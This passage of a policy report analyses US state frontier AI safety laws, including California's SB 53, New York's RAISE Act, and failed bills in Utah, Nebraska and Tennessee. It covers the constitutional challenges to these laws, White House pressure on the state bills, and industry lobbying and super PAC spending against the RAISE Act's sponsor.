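|---|---|---|
| Basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses | Little reason | They help customers compare products, as under AB 2013 |
| Description of the company's tests and safeguards | The state chooses the topics | Leading developers had published such policies voluntarily |
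| Assessment of catastrophic risk | It calls for a judgement on a disputed subject, as in *NetChoice* | The company reaches its own conclusion |
| Plan for models used only inside the company | No customer is choosing whether to buy the model | A dangerous internal model can still harm the public |
| Incident reports to the state | A company may have to judge whether a model deceived it | They mostly record facts, and only the state receives them |
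| Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk | "Misleading" can be a matter of opinion | States may ban misleading commercial speech |

SB 53 has one advantage over AB 2013, which is that preventing mass deaths is a stronger state interest than helping people choose a chatbot. That would count in California's favour under any of the three tests. Under strict scrutiny, the state would still have to explain why developers must publish their frameworks when it could have asked for them in confidence. It would probably answer that outside experts and employees can catch a company breaking its promises only if they can read the frameworks.

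California's climate laws may be a closer comparison than AB 2013. SB 261 requires large companies to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks and what they are doing about them. These reports resemble frontier AI frameworks in structure. The US District Court for the Central District of California refused to block SB 261 and a companion law on emissions in its *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. If the climate decision that the appeal judges cited in November upheld SB 261 as well, California would have a good answer to *NetChoice*.

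### What the appeals court could decide

The Ninth Circuit's narrowest option would be to agree that training data summaries are commercial speech and affirm the denial of the injunction. SB 53's requirement to disclose basic product information would then be fairly safe, but a company could still argue that a risk assessment is a different kind of speech. If the court also applied *Zauderer* rather than *Central Hudson*, other factual disclosure laws would become easier to defend.

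Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI, applying strict scrutiny to AB 2013, could put nearly any disclosure law at risk, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Almost 30 organisations and individuals signed a brief against xAI. A spokesman for Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, thought the company's chance of winning was "probably pretty low" but wanted to reduce it further.

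Even then, the effect would vary by state. xAI asked for protection only for itself, so the frontier laws would stay in force until someone challenged them. Federal judges in California would have to follow the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, but judges in New York and Illinois belong to other circuits and could reject it.

Colorado's replacement act is also vulnerable to a compelled speech claim, though probably less so than SB 53. From January 2027, developers must give business customers technical documents on a system's intended uses, training data and known limitations, according to Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026). Information that a seller gives a buyer is easier to classify as commercial speech than a published statement on catastrophic risk.

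### The interstate commerce argument

The December 2025 order also relied on an argument about interstate commerce. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between the states, and courts have long inferred from this a limit on the states, called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars them from obstructing that trade even where Congress has passed no law.

Bullock (2025), in *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, traces the dormant Commerce Clause argument against state AI laws to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published it in September 2025. Supporters of the argument generally accept that these laws treat local and out-of-state companies alike. They rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which lets a court strike down such a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Andreessen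 Horowitz argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act claimed large safety benefits for residents but were unlikely to deliver them, which would leave almost nothing to justify a heavy burden on a national market.

Bullock, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, called the argument "legally meritless" when applied to the laws that the draft order named. He relies mainly on *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the 2023 ruling that upheld California's pork law even though farmers in other states would have had to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. Bullock reads the ruling to mean that a state law generally survives this kind of challenge unless it deliberately favours local businesses over out-of-state ones.

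*Pike* itself is also little help to challengers. Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that they would carry Arizona's name, and the Court contrasted this with safety rules, which it gives states more room to make. Bullock thinks judges will let legislators decide whether the RAISE Act would make New Yorkers safer.

After *Ross*, a developer with strong evidence of high costs could still get past the first stage of a lawsuit. Six of the nine justices accepted that a court may weigh a law's burdens against its benefits, and four would have let the pork producers try to prove their case.

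That evidence would be hard to find for the three frontier laws. They share most of their wording, so a company can use one framework in all three states with small changes. A company that reports incidents within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The laws place their heaviest duties on the largest companies, which weakens the complaint about small start-ups. Several of the leading developers are based in California, so SB 53 does not appear to protect local firms against outsiders.

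New York and Illinois are somewhat more exposed to challenge because both require disclosure statements and Illinois also requires yearly audits. But these filings and audits cost much less than rebuilding farms, and both states can cite safety as their reason.

Bullock expected the main frontier laws to survive but accepted that a state could lose if, for example, it imposed burdens on out-of-state developers and exempted its own. As Barnes & Thornburg describe, xAI made the *Pike* argument against Colorado, but no judge has considered it. xAI left it out of its California suit.

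### "Truthful outputs" and the limits of the FCC

The Federal Trade Commission's theory about "truthful outputs" also has little force against a disclosure law, because a developer can publish a framework and report an incident without changing any of its model's answers. Legal 500 describes the proposed policy as dealing with AI systems steered toward undisclosed objectives, and a law that requires developers to describe their safeguards reduces what they leave undisclosed. For example, a model's refusal to help make a nerve agent does not deceive the user if the developer's framework says the model will refuse such requests.

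A federal disclosure standard would be a more direct threat, but the FCC probably lacks the authority to create one. Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preemption, has conceded this, and Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, essentially agreed with him. The Communications Act covers "information services" as well as telecommunications services, but Bullock concludes from existing precedents that AI systems are not information services either.

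Calling AI an information service might not help the FCC preempt state laws, because the agency has little power to regulate such services. In *ACA Connects v. Bonta* (2022), the Ninth Circuit let California enforce its net neutrality law after the FCC had classified broadband as an information service and given up most of its control over broadband. The court held that the agency could not preempt state rules in an area it lacked authority to regulate.

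When the Biden administration tried to make frontier developers report to the Commerce Department, it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. Bullock knew of no similar power for the FCC. He suggested that the commission might instead draft a standard for Congress to enact, which would solve the legal problem but require a vote.

### Federal suits over frontier laws

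As of early December 2026, no reports had appeared of the Justice Department suing over SB 53, the RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315, or joining anyone else's suit against them. Broadband Breakfast's November 29 review of a year of federal action mentions no department suit other than the one against Colorado. This evidence is indirect, but the press would very likely have reported a federal case against California's best-known AI law.

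Outside observers have offered several explanations for why the department held back, but none has been proven. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, gave three in a June 2026 Washington Legal Foundation post about state AI laws in general.

His best-supported explanation is that the department relied on a private company, xAI, to start the Colorado case and would find it harder to sue alone. It joined that case on xAI's equal protection claim, and a suit over a frontier law would probably have no such claim. The government cannot always sue by itself to defend other people's constitutional rights. In 1980, for example, a federal appeals court dismissed its suit against Philadelphia over police abuse because Congress had not authorised the suit. xAI would be an obvious partner, but its suits in California and Colorado do not challenge SB 53.

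Jung also pointed out that lawsuits are slow and deal with one law at a time, but this did not stop the department from joining the Colorado case. His third explanation is that the administration shifted its attention to Congress in March 2026, when it published a legislative framework. The timing only partly fits, because the department joined the Colorado case a month later.

The Justice Department challenged Colorado's act without the Commerce Department's list of "onerous" laws, so the missing list does little to explain why the department has not challenged California's SB 53. The start dates do not explain much either, since SB 53 is already in force and the department challenged Colorado's act before it took effect.

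A more convincing reason is that the available arguments are weak. To challenge SB 53, the department would have to rely on interstate commerce, on existing federal regulations that hardly mention AI, or on a speech claim that a company would more naturally bring. A loss would also strengthen the other frontier laws. This reasoning fits what the department has done, but no official has confirmed it.

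The White House may also have cared less about frontier laws than about Colorado's act. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reports that the attorney general told the task force in a memo to consult David Sacks on which laws to challenge. Sacks had objected much more strongly to Colorado's act than to SB 53. This evidence is circumstantial, and Sacks had also left open the possibility of suing California or New York.

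## White House pressure on frontier safety bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee

The Justice Department has not sued over a frontier safety law, but in early 2026 the White House tried to stop or narrow several frontier safety bills. The best-documented cases are three Republican-sponsored bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee, none of which passed. Each combined rules on catastrophic risk, much like those in California and New York, with rules to protect children from harmful chatbots.

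### What Utah's HB 286 required

Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, introduced HB 286 in January 2026. The version his committee approved, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), set almost the same thresholds as California's SB 53: 10^26 computing operations for a model and $500 million in annual revenue for a large developer. Most of the duties applied to large developers.

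Each developer would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan with much the same content as the frontier AI framework in SB 53.

A large developer also needed a child protection plan if it ran a chatbot with at least one million monthly users that minors were likely to use. The plan covered the risk that the chatbot would act toward a minor in a way that, if a human did it, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. Before releasing a new model, the developer had to publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

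HB 286 gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. If a critical incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they had 24 hours to tell the police or another public safety agency. The bill counted more events as incidents than SB 53 does. A theft of model weights qualified even if nobody was hurt, as did a loss of control that materially raised catastrophic risk. The maximum penalties were $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, the same as in New York.

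The bill also protected employees who reported violations or specific and substantial threats to public safety, whether to the state or through a company's own reporting process. Large developers had to allow anonymous reports and send monthly updates to employees who made reports. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue for reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs. Employees who knowingly or recklessly made false claims had no protection and could have to pay the company's legal fees.

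The administration had objected that Colorado's act pushed companies to alter truthful outputs. It could not make that objection to HB 286 because the bill contained no rules on biased decisions.

### The "unfixable" memo

A Utah House committee unanimously approved HB 286 in late January. On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate. The office wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". The memo gives no legal argument and cites no specific provision as the problem.

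In its story on the memo, Axios reported that White House officials had also spoken to Fiefia several times over two weeks and urged him not to move the bill forward. A source who described the conversations said the officials never proposed changes that would make the bill acceptable. Fiefia responded that he appreciated the White House's engagement and hoped to find common ground.

The bill's first delay came a week before the memo, so the memo did not cause it. FastDemocracy's legislative tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that the House "circled" HB 286 on February 5, which put it on hold without a vote. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* reports that Majority Leader Casey Snider moved to circle the bill some days after the memo. Both accounts can be right if the House took up the bill again in mid-February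 and then set it aside a second time. The calls to Fiefia may also have begun before February 5.

The House never held a final vote on HB 286, and on March 6 it filed the bill among those that had not passed, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

The best evidence that the White House influenced this outcome comes from House Speaker Mike Schultz, who said he understood some of the administration's concerns about a state "telling the federal government around what to do on national security" (Cabrera, 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations*). He added that the House would keep studying the proposal.

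Schultz's description does not match HB 286, which gave the federal government no instructions. The bill excluded lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and let developers redact documents to protect national security. He may have meant that the federal government usually takes the lead on bioweapons and cyberattacks, which is a more reasonable objection.

Schultz said the House would "for sure" pursue another of Fiefia's bills, the Companion Chatbot Safety Act. The bill required companion chatbots to remind minors every hour that they were not talking to a human and to offer crisis resources to users who expressed suicidal thoughts. It also barred the chatbots from encouraging minors to harm themselves. The House had passed it by late February. Cabrera reported no White House objection to this bill.

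### Disagreement among Utah Republicans

Governor Spencer Cox disagreed with the administration, and *White House AI Policy Update*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, quotes his view that "regulation should be left to the states". He also argued that a state could support innovation and still regulate AI, particularly to protect children, according to PYMNTS's *Failed Utah AI Bill Highlights Ongoing Conflict Between States and Feds* (2026). Neither remark specifically endorses HB 286.

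Utah's Republican leaders were warier of regulating how companies develop AI, because they thought strict rules could drive developers to countries with laxer ones. Fiefia told the House committee that his bill would not do this, and that it only asked companies to explain how they would keep children and the public safe, and to report incidents.

Some conservatives outside the legislature took his side. Justin Haskins of the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, agreed with the White House about resisting "left-wing AI regulation" but did not consider HB 286 an example of it. He argued in the Washington Examiner's *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026) that the administration should have proposed fixes for any flaws in the bill. ParentsRISE!, a parents' group that campaigns for online safety, made a similar complaint to the governor and legislative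 leaders.

### Nebraska's LB 1083

Axios reported that White House officials had also pressed lawmakers in Nebraska and Tennessee for changes. The three states' bills began with similar frontier rules, but the Nebraska and Tennessee bills applied their child safety rules to many more companies.

| | Utah HB 286 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Tennessee SB 2171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main frontier duties | Frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue | As in Utah | As in Utah |
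| Child safety duties | The same developers, if they run a chatbot with one million monthly users | Any company with such a chatbot and at least $25 million in revenue | As in Nebraska |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Change after White House contact | None | Narrowed to chatbots | Narrowed to chatbots |
| Outcome | No final House vote | Postponed indefinitely, April 17 | Died in the Senate |

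In the Nebraska Legislature, Senator Tanya Storer's *Legislative Bill 1083* (2026) required large frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk and large chatbot companies to publish plans for child safety. Both had to report incidents within 15 days. Every three months, large frontier developers had to give the attorney general a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models. Companies could follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of Nebraska's if the attorney general approved it as equivalent or stricter.

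The Nebraska Legislature reported that Storer told the committee the bill complied with Trump's December 2025 order because the order allowed states to regulate AI as it relates to minors. Supporters at the hearing included the attorney general's office, the Nebraska Catholic Conference and Mothers Against Media Addiction. No opponent testified, and the committee backed the bill 7–0, according to the Legislature's committee statement. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill in a March 18 letter, *LB 1083* (2026).

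Axios reported that an amendment narrowed the bill to chatbots. Storer did not respond to Axios's questions, so the link between the White House's contact and the amendment is less certain than in Tennessee. LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026) records that the legislature postponed the bill indefinitely on April 17, which ended it. LegiScan lists the original version as the latest text, which suggests that the legislature never formally adopted the narrower version.

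On the same day, Nebraska's governor signed a different bill that included a Conversational Artificial Intelligence Safety Act. The bill had passed 49 to 0 (BillSponsor's *Nebraska Legislature Bill 525*, 2026). Nebraska therefore enacted a chatbot law but no frontier safety law. Storer later sponsored a study of what the state should do about AI risks to public safety (PRIA's *Nebraska LR421*).

### Tennessee's SB 2171

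Tennessee provides the clearest evidence of what the White House wanted to remove. Senator Ken Yager's SB 2171 and its House companion, HB 1898, originally required safety plans from frontier developers and chatbot companies. LegiList's *HB 1898* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation, $3 million for later ones, and $50,000 per violation for a chatbot company.

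On March 24, Yager promoted the full bill to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*. On April 7, he asked the Commerce and Labor Committee to remove the bill's frontier rules. "This bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House," he said at the hearing, Axios reported. He said a phone call that morning had led to an amendment to "delete some portions of the bill". He said the amended bill regulated only chatbots and did "not regulate an entity simply because they are a frontier developer".

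Citizen Portal's *Committee narrows AI bill to child‑safety reporting and transparency; advances to calendar* (2026), a machine-written summary of the hearing, reports that the narrower bill still required chatbot companies to publish child safety plans, summarise their risk assessments before releasing new models and report incidents within 15 days. The thresholds and the $50,000 penalty match the chatbot half of the original bill. The committee approved the narrower version by 6 votes to 3.

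StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) confirms that the White House reviewed the bill, citing Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that had also testified for Nebraska's bill. A week after the hearing, StateScoop still described the bill as imposing duties on frontier developers, but Yager's account is better evidence of what the Senate amendment did.

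The narrower bill also failed. On April 15, the Senate sent SB 2171 back to committee. The House passed HB 1898 the next day by 94 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026), but the Senate did not vote on it. BillTrack50's *TN SB2171* (2026) lists the Senate bill as dead on April 24. *Research Plan* (2026), by the state advisory commission TACIR, confirms that the proposal did not pass. The only chatbot regulation Tennessee enacted that session bars chatbots from posing as qualified mental health professionals. The legislature turned two other chatbot bills into studies.

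Technology trade groups had also opposed Tennessee's proposal. The day before the hearing, NetChoice (2026) warned senators that it would force a Nashville start-up with a dozen employees and $3 million in funding to hire outside auditors, but such a company would have been far below the bill's revenue thresholds. NetChoice's argument about compelled speech was better. A company could make the same argument against SB 53, but the Ninth Circuit's rulings would not bind a court in Tennessee.

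CCIA, the other trade group, claimed in *HB 1898* (2026), its letter on the House bill, that California and New York had moved away from similar "catastrophic risk" language. The definition in Tennessee's original draft was in fact very close to the ones those states enacted. But the draft's incident reporting rules were broader, because they covered stolen model weights even when nobody was injured.

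CCIA also noted that HB 1898 would become void once Congress enacted a federal AI framework. The group opposed the bill anyway, because a federal law might take years and companies would have to comply with Tennessee's rules in the meantime.

### Pressure or ordinary policy discussions

The White House did not answer Axios' questions about Utah. Asked about Nebraska and Tennessee, a White House official cited its March legislative framework and said the administration was "eager to work with partners" on it. A person familiar with the contacts told Axios that the bills came up in broader conversations with state officials about the president's priorities. Other sources called the contacts inappropriate pressure, and one Republican state legislator complained about "unelected bureaucrats".

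Federal officials often tell state legislators what they think of a bill, and Yager openly described the White House's advice as a suggestion. The Tennessee case therefore looks like a negotiation, though the White House had much more power. The Utah case is harder to describe that way because the White House neither explained its objection nor offered terms.

The White House may have called the bill "unfixable" because it objected to any state writing its own frontier rules. That would fit David Sacks's earlier complaint about 50 separate reporting regimes, which Fiefia could not have addressed by redrafting his bill. Another possible concern, raised by Axios, is that similar laws in several states could become a national standard without a vote in Congress.

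The administration's control of federal money may also have made its advice harder to ignore. MultiState reported that opponents of a broad AI liability bill in Missouri warned that the state could lose $900 million in broadband funding. The reports on Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee do not describe an explicit threat of this kind.

### Child safety and the missing comparison

Combining child safety with frontier rules did not protect the frontier rules. Storer had relied on the order's child safety exemption, but that exemption covers only the legislation that the White House proposes to Congress. NetChoice told Tennessee senators that the exemption would not cover plans for catastrophic risk anyway. The White House suggested an amendment to SB 2171 that kept the child safety rules and removed the frontier rules, so the child safety rules were probably not the main reason it opposed the Tennessee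 bill.

The signed executive order omitted the draft's criticism of SB 53, but within about two months White House officials were trying to stop a Republican legislator from passing a similar law. The omission therefore did not mean that the administration would accept frontier safety laws in other states.

The cases cannot show whether the White House opposed frontier safety laws more than algorithmic discrimination laws. A fair comparison would require a discrimination bill close to passing in a Republican state, and there is no report of White House contact over such a bill. Missouri's bill dealt with liability, not discrimination.

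The Nebraska Legislature had a discrimination bill before it at the same time as LB 1083. *Legislative Bill 642* (2025), introduced by Senator Eliot Bostar, a Democrat, defined algorithmic discrimination as a use of AI that violates existing anti-discrimination law. Like Colorado's act, it required impact assessments, but it did not advance in 2026, according to ungovr, a site that tracks AI regulation. The White House had little reason to call anyone about a stalled bill, so its apparent silence does not indicate approval. Ten weeks after the Utah memo, the Justice Department went to court in Colorado, where a discrimination law was about to take effect.

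## New York's RAISE Act and the industry campaign

While the White House worked against state AI laws, technology companies and investors ran their own campaign, which in New York targeted the RAISE Act, a frontier safety law. Trade groups urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the act in June 2025. In November, a political group set out to defeat the act's lead sponsor, Assembly Member Alex Bores, in his run for Congress.

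### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported when the group launched in August 2025 that it was putting $100 million toward supporting friendly candidates in both parties and opposing politicians it saw as holding the industry back.

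Almost all of the money raised by the super PAC Leading the Future came from four people. It had raised $75.5 million by March 31, 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on Federal Election Commission filings. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had given $12.5 million each. The Brockmans gave in their own names, so their donations do not establish OpenAI's position on any law.

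The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a news article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, but its FEC filing for that year showed $50.3 million, NOTUS reported. The higher figure may include pledges or money for affiliated groups.

One of those affiliates, Think Big, spent $8.16 million opposing Bores and received $24.5 million of the $25 million it raised from Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Its next largest listed expenditure was $1.43 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., another Democrat. Most of the spending against Bores came after mid-February. The running total was about $1.2 million in the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) for February 14 and $6.5 million in the FEC report for June 10, two weeks before the primary.

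The advertisements that reporters described attacked Bores on subjects other than AI safety. In January 2026, he sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter alleging that an ad made false statements about his work with Palantir, a data company. By then, Think Big had recorded spending $326,000 on that ad and nearly $120,000 on an earlier one, according to City & State New York (2026). Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reported that other ads attacked him for taking donations from Palantir employees and for receiving support from rival super PACs. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors. The group presumably expected Democratic voters in Manhattan to dislike Palantir more than a safety law for AI companies.

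Both FEC reports list the same payee, a Nevada company called Lantern Production Consultants. In May 2026, the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter election finance rules, filed a complaint with the FEC alleging that Think Big and its sister group American Mission were unlawfully hiding who was really being paid.

Supporters of AI safety rules spent more than twice as much on Bores's side. Transformer gives these figures for the pro-Bores groups and for Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, who backed his main opponent, Micah Lasher:

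| Spender | Aim | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Defeat Bores | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Elect Bores | More than $13 million | Public First, a network that Anthropic funds indirectly |
| You Can Push Back | Elect Bores | $3.3 million | Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency executive |
| Dream NYC | Elect Bores | $2.5 million | AI workers and people with links to effective altruism and AI safety |
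| Michael Bloomberg | Elect Lasher | At least $10 million | His own |

Transformer has also reported that Anthropic's donations cannot be used to influence elections, so the $13 million cannot simply be counted as Anthropic's. Some Anthropic employees gave directly, including Daniel Ziegler, who contributed $290,000 of the $402,510 that Dream NYC raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's tracker page for the group.

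CBS News projected in *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12* (2026) that Lasher had won the June 23 Democratic primary. With most votes counted, he had 39 per cent to Bores's 35.

It is hard to credit Leading the Future with Bores's defeat. Lasher was the protégé of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had Hochul's endorsement. Bores's chances on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10 per cent when Leading the Future entered the race to 31 per cent the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national press coverage and probably some of his outside money. The industry also did not gain a clear ally, since Lasher used his victory speech to disown the AI companies on both sides.

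The group's choice of target is better evidence of its priorities than its ads are. Bores was the only candidate it had opposed by the time of the primary, and it spent more on his race than on any other. Transformer compares this with the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 as a warning to other politicians. State legislators could conclude that sponsoring a frontier safety law can bring millions of dollars in attack ads.

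RAISE may not have been the only reason for the industry campaign against Bores. He also ran on mandatory independent testing of frontier models and a possible "kill switch", and in April 2026 he proposed taxing AI use and equity in AI companies to compensate displaced workers. An investor in AI companies could accept the final version of RAISE and still want to keep him out of Congress because of these proposals.

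Leading the Future had $31.5 million left at the end of June, after passing $20 million to its two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

### What trade groups objected to in RAISE

The trade groups, unlike the ads, argued about the text of the bill. On May 12, 2025, eight organisations and one think-tank official sent legislators a joint letter, which appears as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The signatories included CCIA, NetChoice, Chamber of Progress and the Business Software Alliance. They made four main objections:

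- The bill's reviews, tests and annual audits would delay new models and burden start-ups most.
- Developers would be liable when other people misused their models, which the groups compared to blaming a carmaker for every accident.
- New York would become a national regulator, because the bill reached developers with no direct business ties to the state.
- Supporters had not demonstrated that the rules would make AI safer.

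After the legislature passed the bill, CCIA (2025) asked Hochul to veto it. It argued mainly that developers who publish their models openly cannot supervise every user and might have to stop publishing them. The AI Alliance also objected on behalf of open-source developers. Hedger (2025), writing for NetChoice, argued in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* that the bill would wrongly place liability on developers and add to a patchwork of state rules.

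The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, ran a public campaign. Its *Protect New York's Tech Economy* disputed the claim that the RAISE Act covered only the largest developers. At that stage, the bill applied to companies that had spent $100 million on training. The network argued that this total built up over a company's whole life, so every start-up would eventually reach it. It added that the bill also covered "distilled" models, which developers train on a larger model's output, even if those models cost only $5 million.

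Many start-ups would never spend $100 million on training, so "every" was an exaggeration. The final act addresses the point more directly by limiting its heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The final act also answers several other objections. It doesn't require audits, and its main penalties are for a developer's failure to meet its own disclosure duties, not for what others do with its model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes how Hochul and the legislature agreed on these changes only when she signed the act, so the 2025 veto requests are evidence of what the groups thought of a stricter bill. The complaint that the act reaches beyond New York's borders still applies.

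Industry pressure does not fully explain the rewrite. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that people close to the bill expected lobbying to weaken it, though a veto seemed unlikely after California had passed SB 53. But people quoted in Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* said Hochul's proposal to bring the bill close to SB 53 went further than Tech:NYC, the state's technology lobby, had asked. Tech:NYC had preferred some of RAISE's language to California's. One person quoted in the article saw little difference between signing the proposal and vetoing the bill, since large developers already had to follow the same rules in California.

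### Where the companies stood

The leading AI companies have been less hostile to frontier laws than their trade groups have, and several accepted measures in late 2025 that they had resisted earlier that year.

Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent, although SB 53 and RAISE impose no duties on it directly because it is an investor rather than a frontier developer. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, praised some provisions but objected to regulating how companies develop AI. Earlier that month, the firm had named RAISE in its constitutional argument against state laws. It generally wants governments to punish harmful uses of AI under existing law.

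OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 to relieve companies of state AI rules if they worked voluntarily with the federal government. In August 2025, it urged California Governor Gavin Newsom to let developers satisfy the state's requirements by following federal or European commitments. After Newsom signed SB 53, the company welcomed the act as a path toward harmonised rules. That December, it expressed support for RAISE while calling for federal legislation. On September 9, 2026, it called for mandatory national regulation, Reuters reported. That call is not in itself a request for preemption, because a national rule could either allow stricter state laws or override them.

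Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, before the legislature had passed it, and supported RAISE in December. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ten-year moratorium in the New York Times that June. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard for frontier developers, which could then preempt state laws on the subject.

In March 2025, Google asked the White House to preempt state rules on frontier AI development, a category that later included SB 53. It was one of the few early preemption requests to focus on frontier rules.

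Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. The company was also setting up its own political groups to support state candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation.

Microsoft's position on the individual statutes is less clear. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium, which would have covered both kinds of law. Microsoft also belongs to the Business Software Alliance, which signed the letter against RAISE.

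Membership in a trade group is weak evidence of a company's position, because these groups often take positions that some members do not share. CCIA, which lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google according to CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance managers, opposed RAISE in June 2025. Three months later, Meta welcomed SB 53. The bills differed, which may partly explain why CCIA and Meta responded differently.

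Most of these statements also predate Illinois's SB 315, so they do not establish what the companies think of mandatory annual audits. xAI is the only large developer that challenged Colorado's act in court.

### Who objected to what in Connecticut's SB 5

Frontier safety laws apply to a few AI developers, while algorithmic discrimination laws also apply to employers, banks, hospitals and the companies that sell them software. If businesses follow their direct interests, most should oppose discrimination laws and ignore frontier safety laws. Connecticut's SB 5 is a good test of this because it covered both frontier developers and automated hiring.

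Connecticut's bill was milder than similar laws. Its frontier section protects whistleblowers who report catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to the death of 50 or more people, according to the Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). Large frontier developers must also give employees an anonymous way to report. Unlike SB 53, the section does not require developers to publish frameworks or report incidents.

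SB 5's employment sections require businesses to notify workers and applicants when automated tools play a part in decisions about them. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that these sections do not require risk assessments and do not use the term "algorithmic discrimination". The sections apply to tools that a business deploys from October 2027. SB 5 also covers companion chatbots, social media feeds, AI subscriptions and workforce training.

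CCIA described its objections more narrowly in public than it did to the legislature. Its March 4 press statement warned about broad definitions, age verification and a fragmented market, but did not mention frontier models or discrimination (CCIA, 2026). According to the committee's summary of testimony in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2026), CCIA objected to the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" and said the non-discrimination rules duplicated existing law.

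The summary and later statements show how other groups divided:

| Group | Frontier whistleblower section | Employment sections |
|---|---|---|
| CCIA | Objected to the definitions | Called the non-discrimination rules unnecessary |
| NetChoice | Called the definition of catastrophic risk too vague | Called the rules duplicative |
| Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) | Worked to confine it to frontier developers | Opposed |
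| Connecticut Bankers Association | No objection in the summary | Questioned the need for them |
| Connecticut Hospital Association | No objection in the summary | Called them unworkable |
| American Staffing Association | No objection in the summary | Opposed the notices after decisions and the opt-out right |

Restaurants, private colleges and care homes for the elderly, many of which use ordinary software to screen applicants or schedule shifts, also complained about the employment rules. A trade group for cable companies wanted the rules to cover only decisions that no human oversees. That would have excluded decisions by a recruiter who reads a score before choosing whom to interview.

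CBIA's account is especially useful because the group represents businesses in general. *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* (2026) explains that CBIA opposed the employment sections because they affect every industry. CBIA also thought special whistleblower rules for AI were unnecessary and might set a precedent, but its practical aim was to keep the duties from applying to companies that only use AI. Once legislators had limited the whistleblower section to frontier developers, it affected few CBIA members.

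The technology groups objected to the bill's provisions on both subjects. On May 6, NetChoice (2026) asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto everything in the bill except its training and research programmes. It argued that "catastrophic risk" could cover almost any capable model, since someone might always misuse a powerful technology. The definition is narrower, because it requires the risk to be foreseeable and material and the harm to be very large. NetChoice argued more convincingly that the wording leaves developers to guess how likely a disaster must be to qualify.

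On employment, NetChoice pointed out that existing law already bans discrimination, whether a person or a machine does it. That is true, but the notices would inform rejected applicants that software was involved, which a ban alone does not do. NetChoice also warned that employers might abandon tools that reduce bias, because under the bill the use of an AI tool "shall not be a defense" to a discrimination claim. An employer could still have offered evidence that it had tested the tool, and the committee's version of the bill expressly encouraged such tests.

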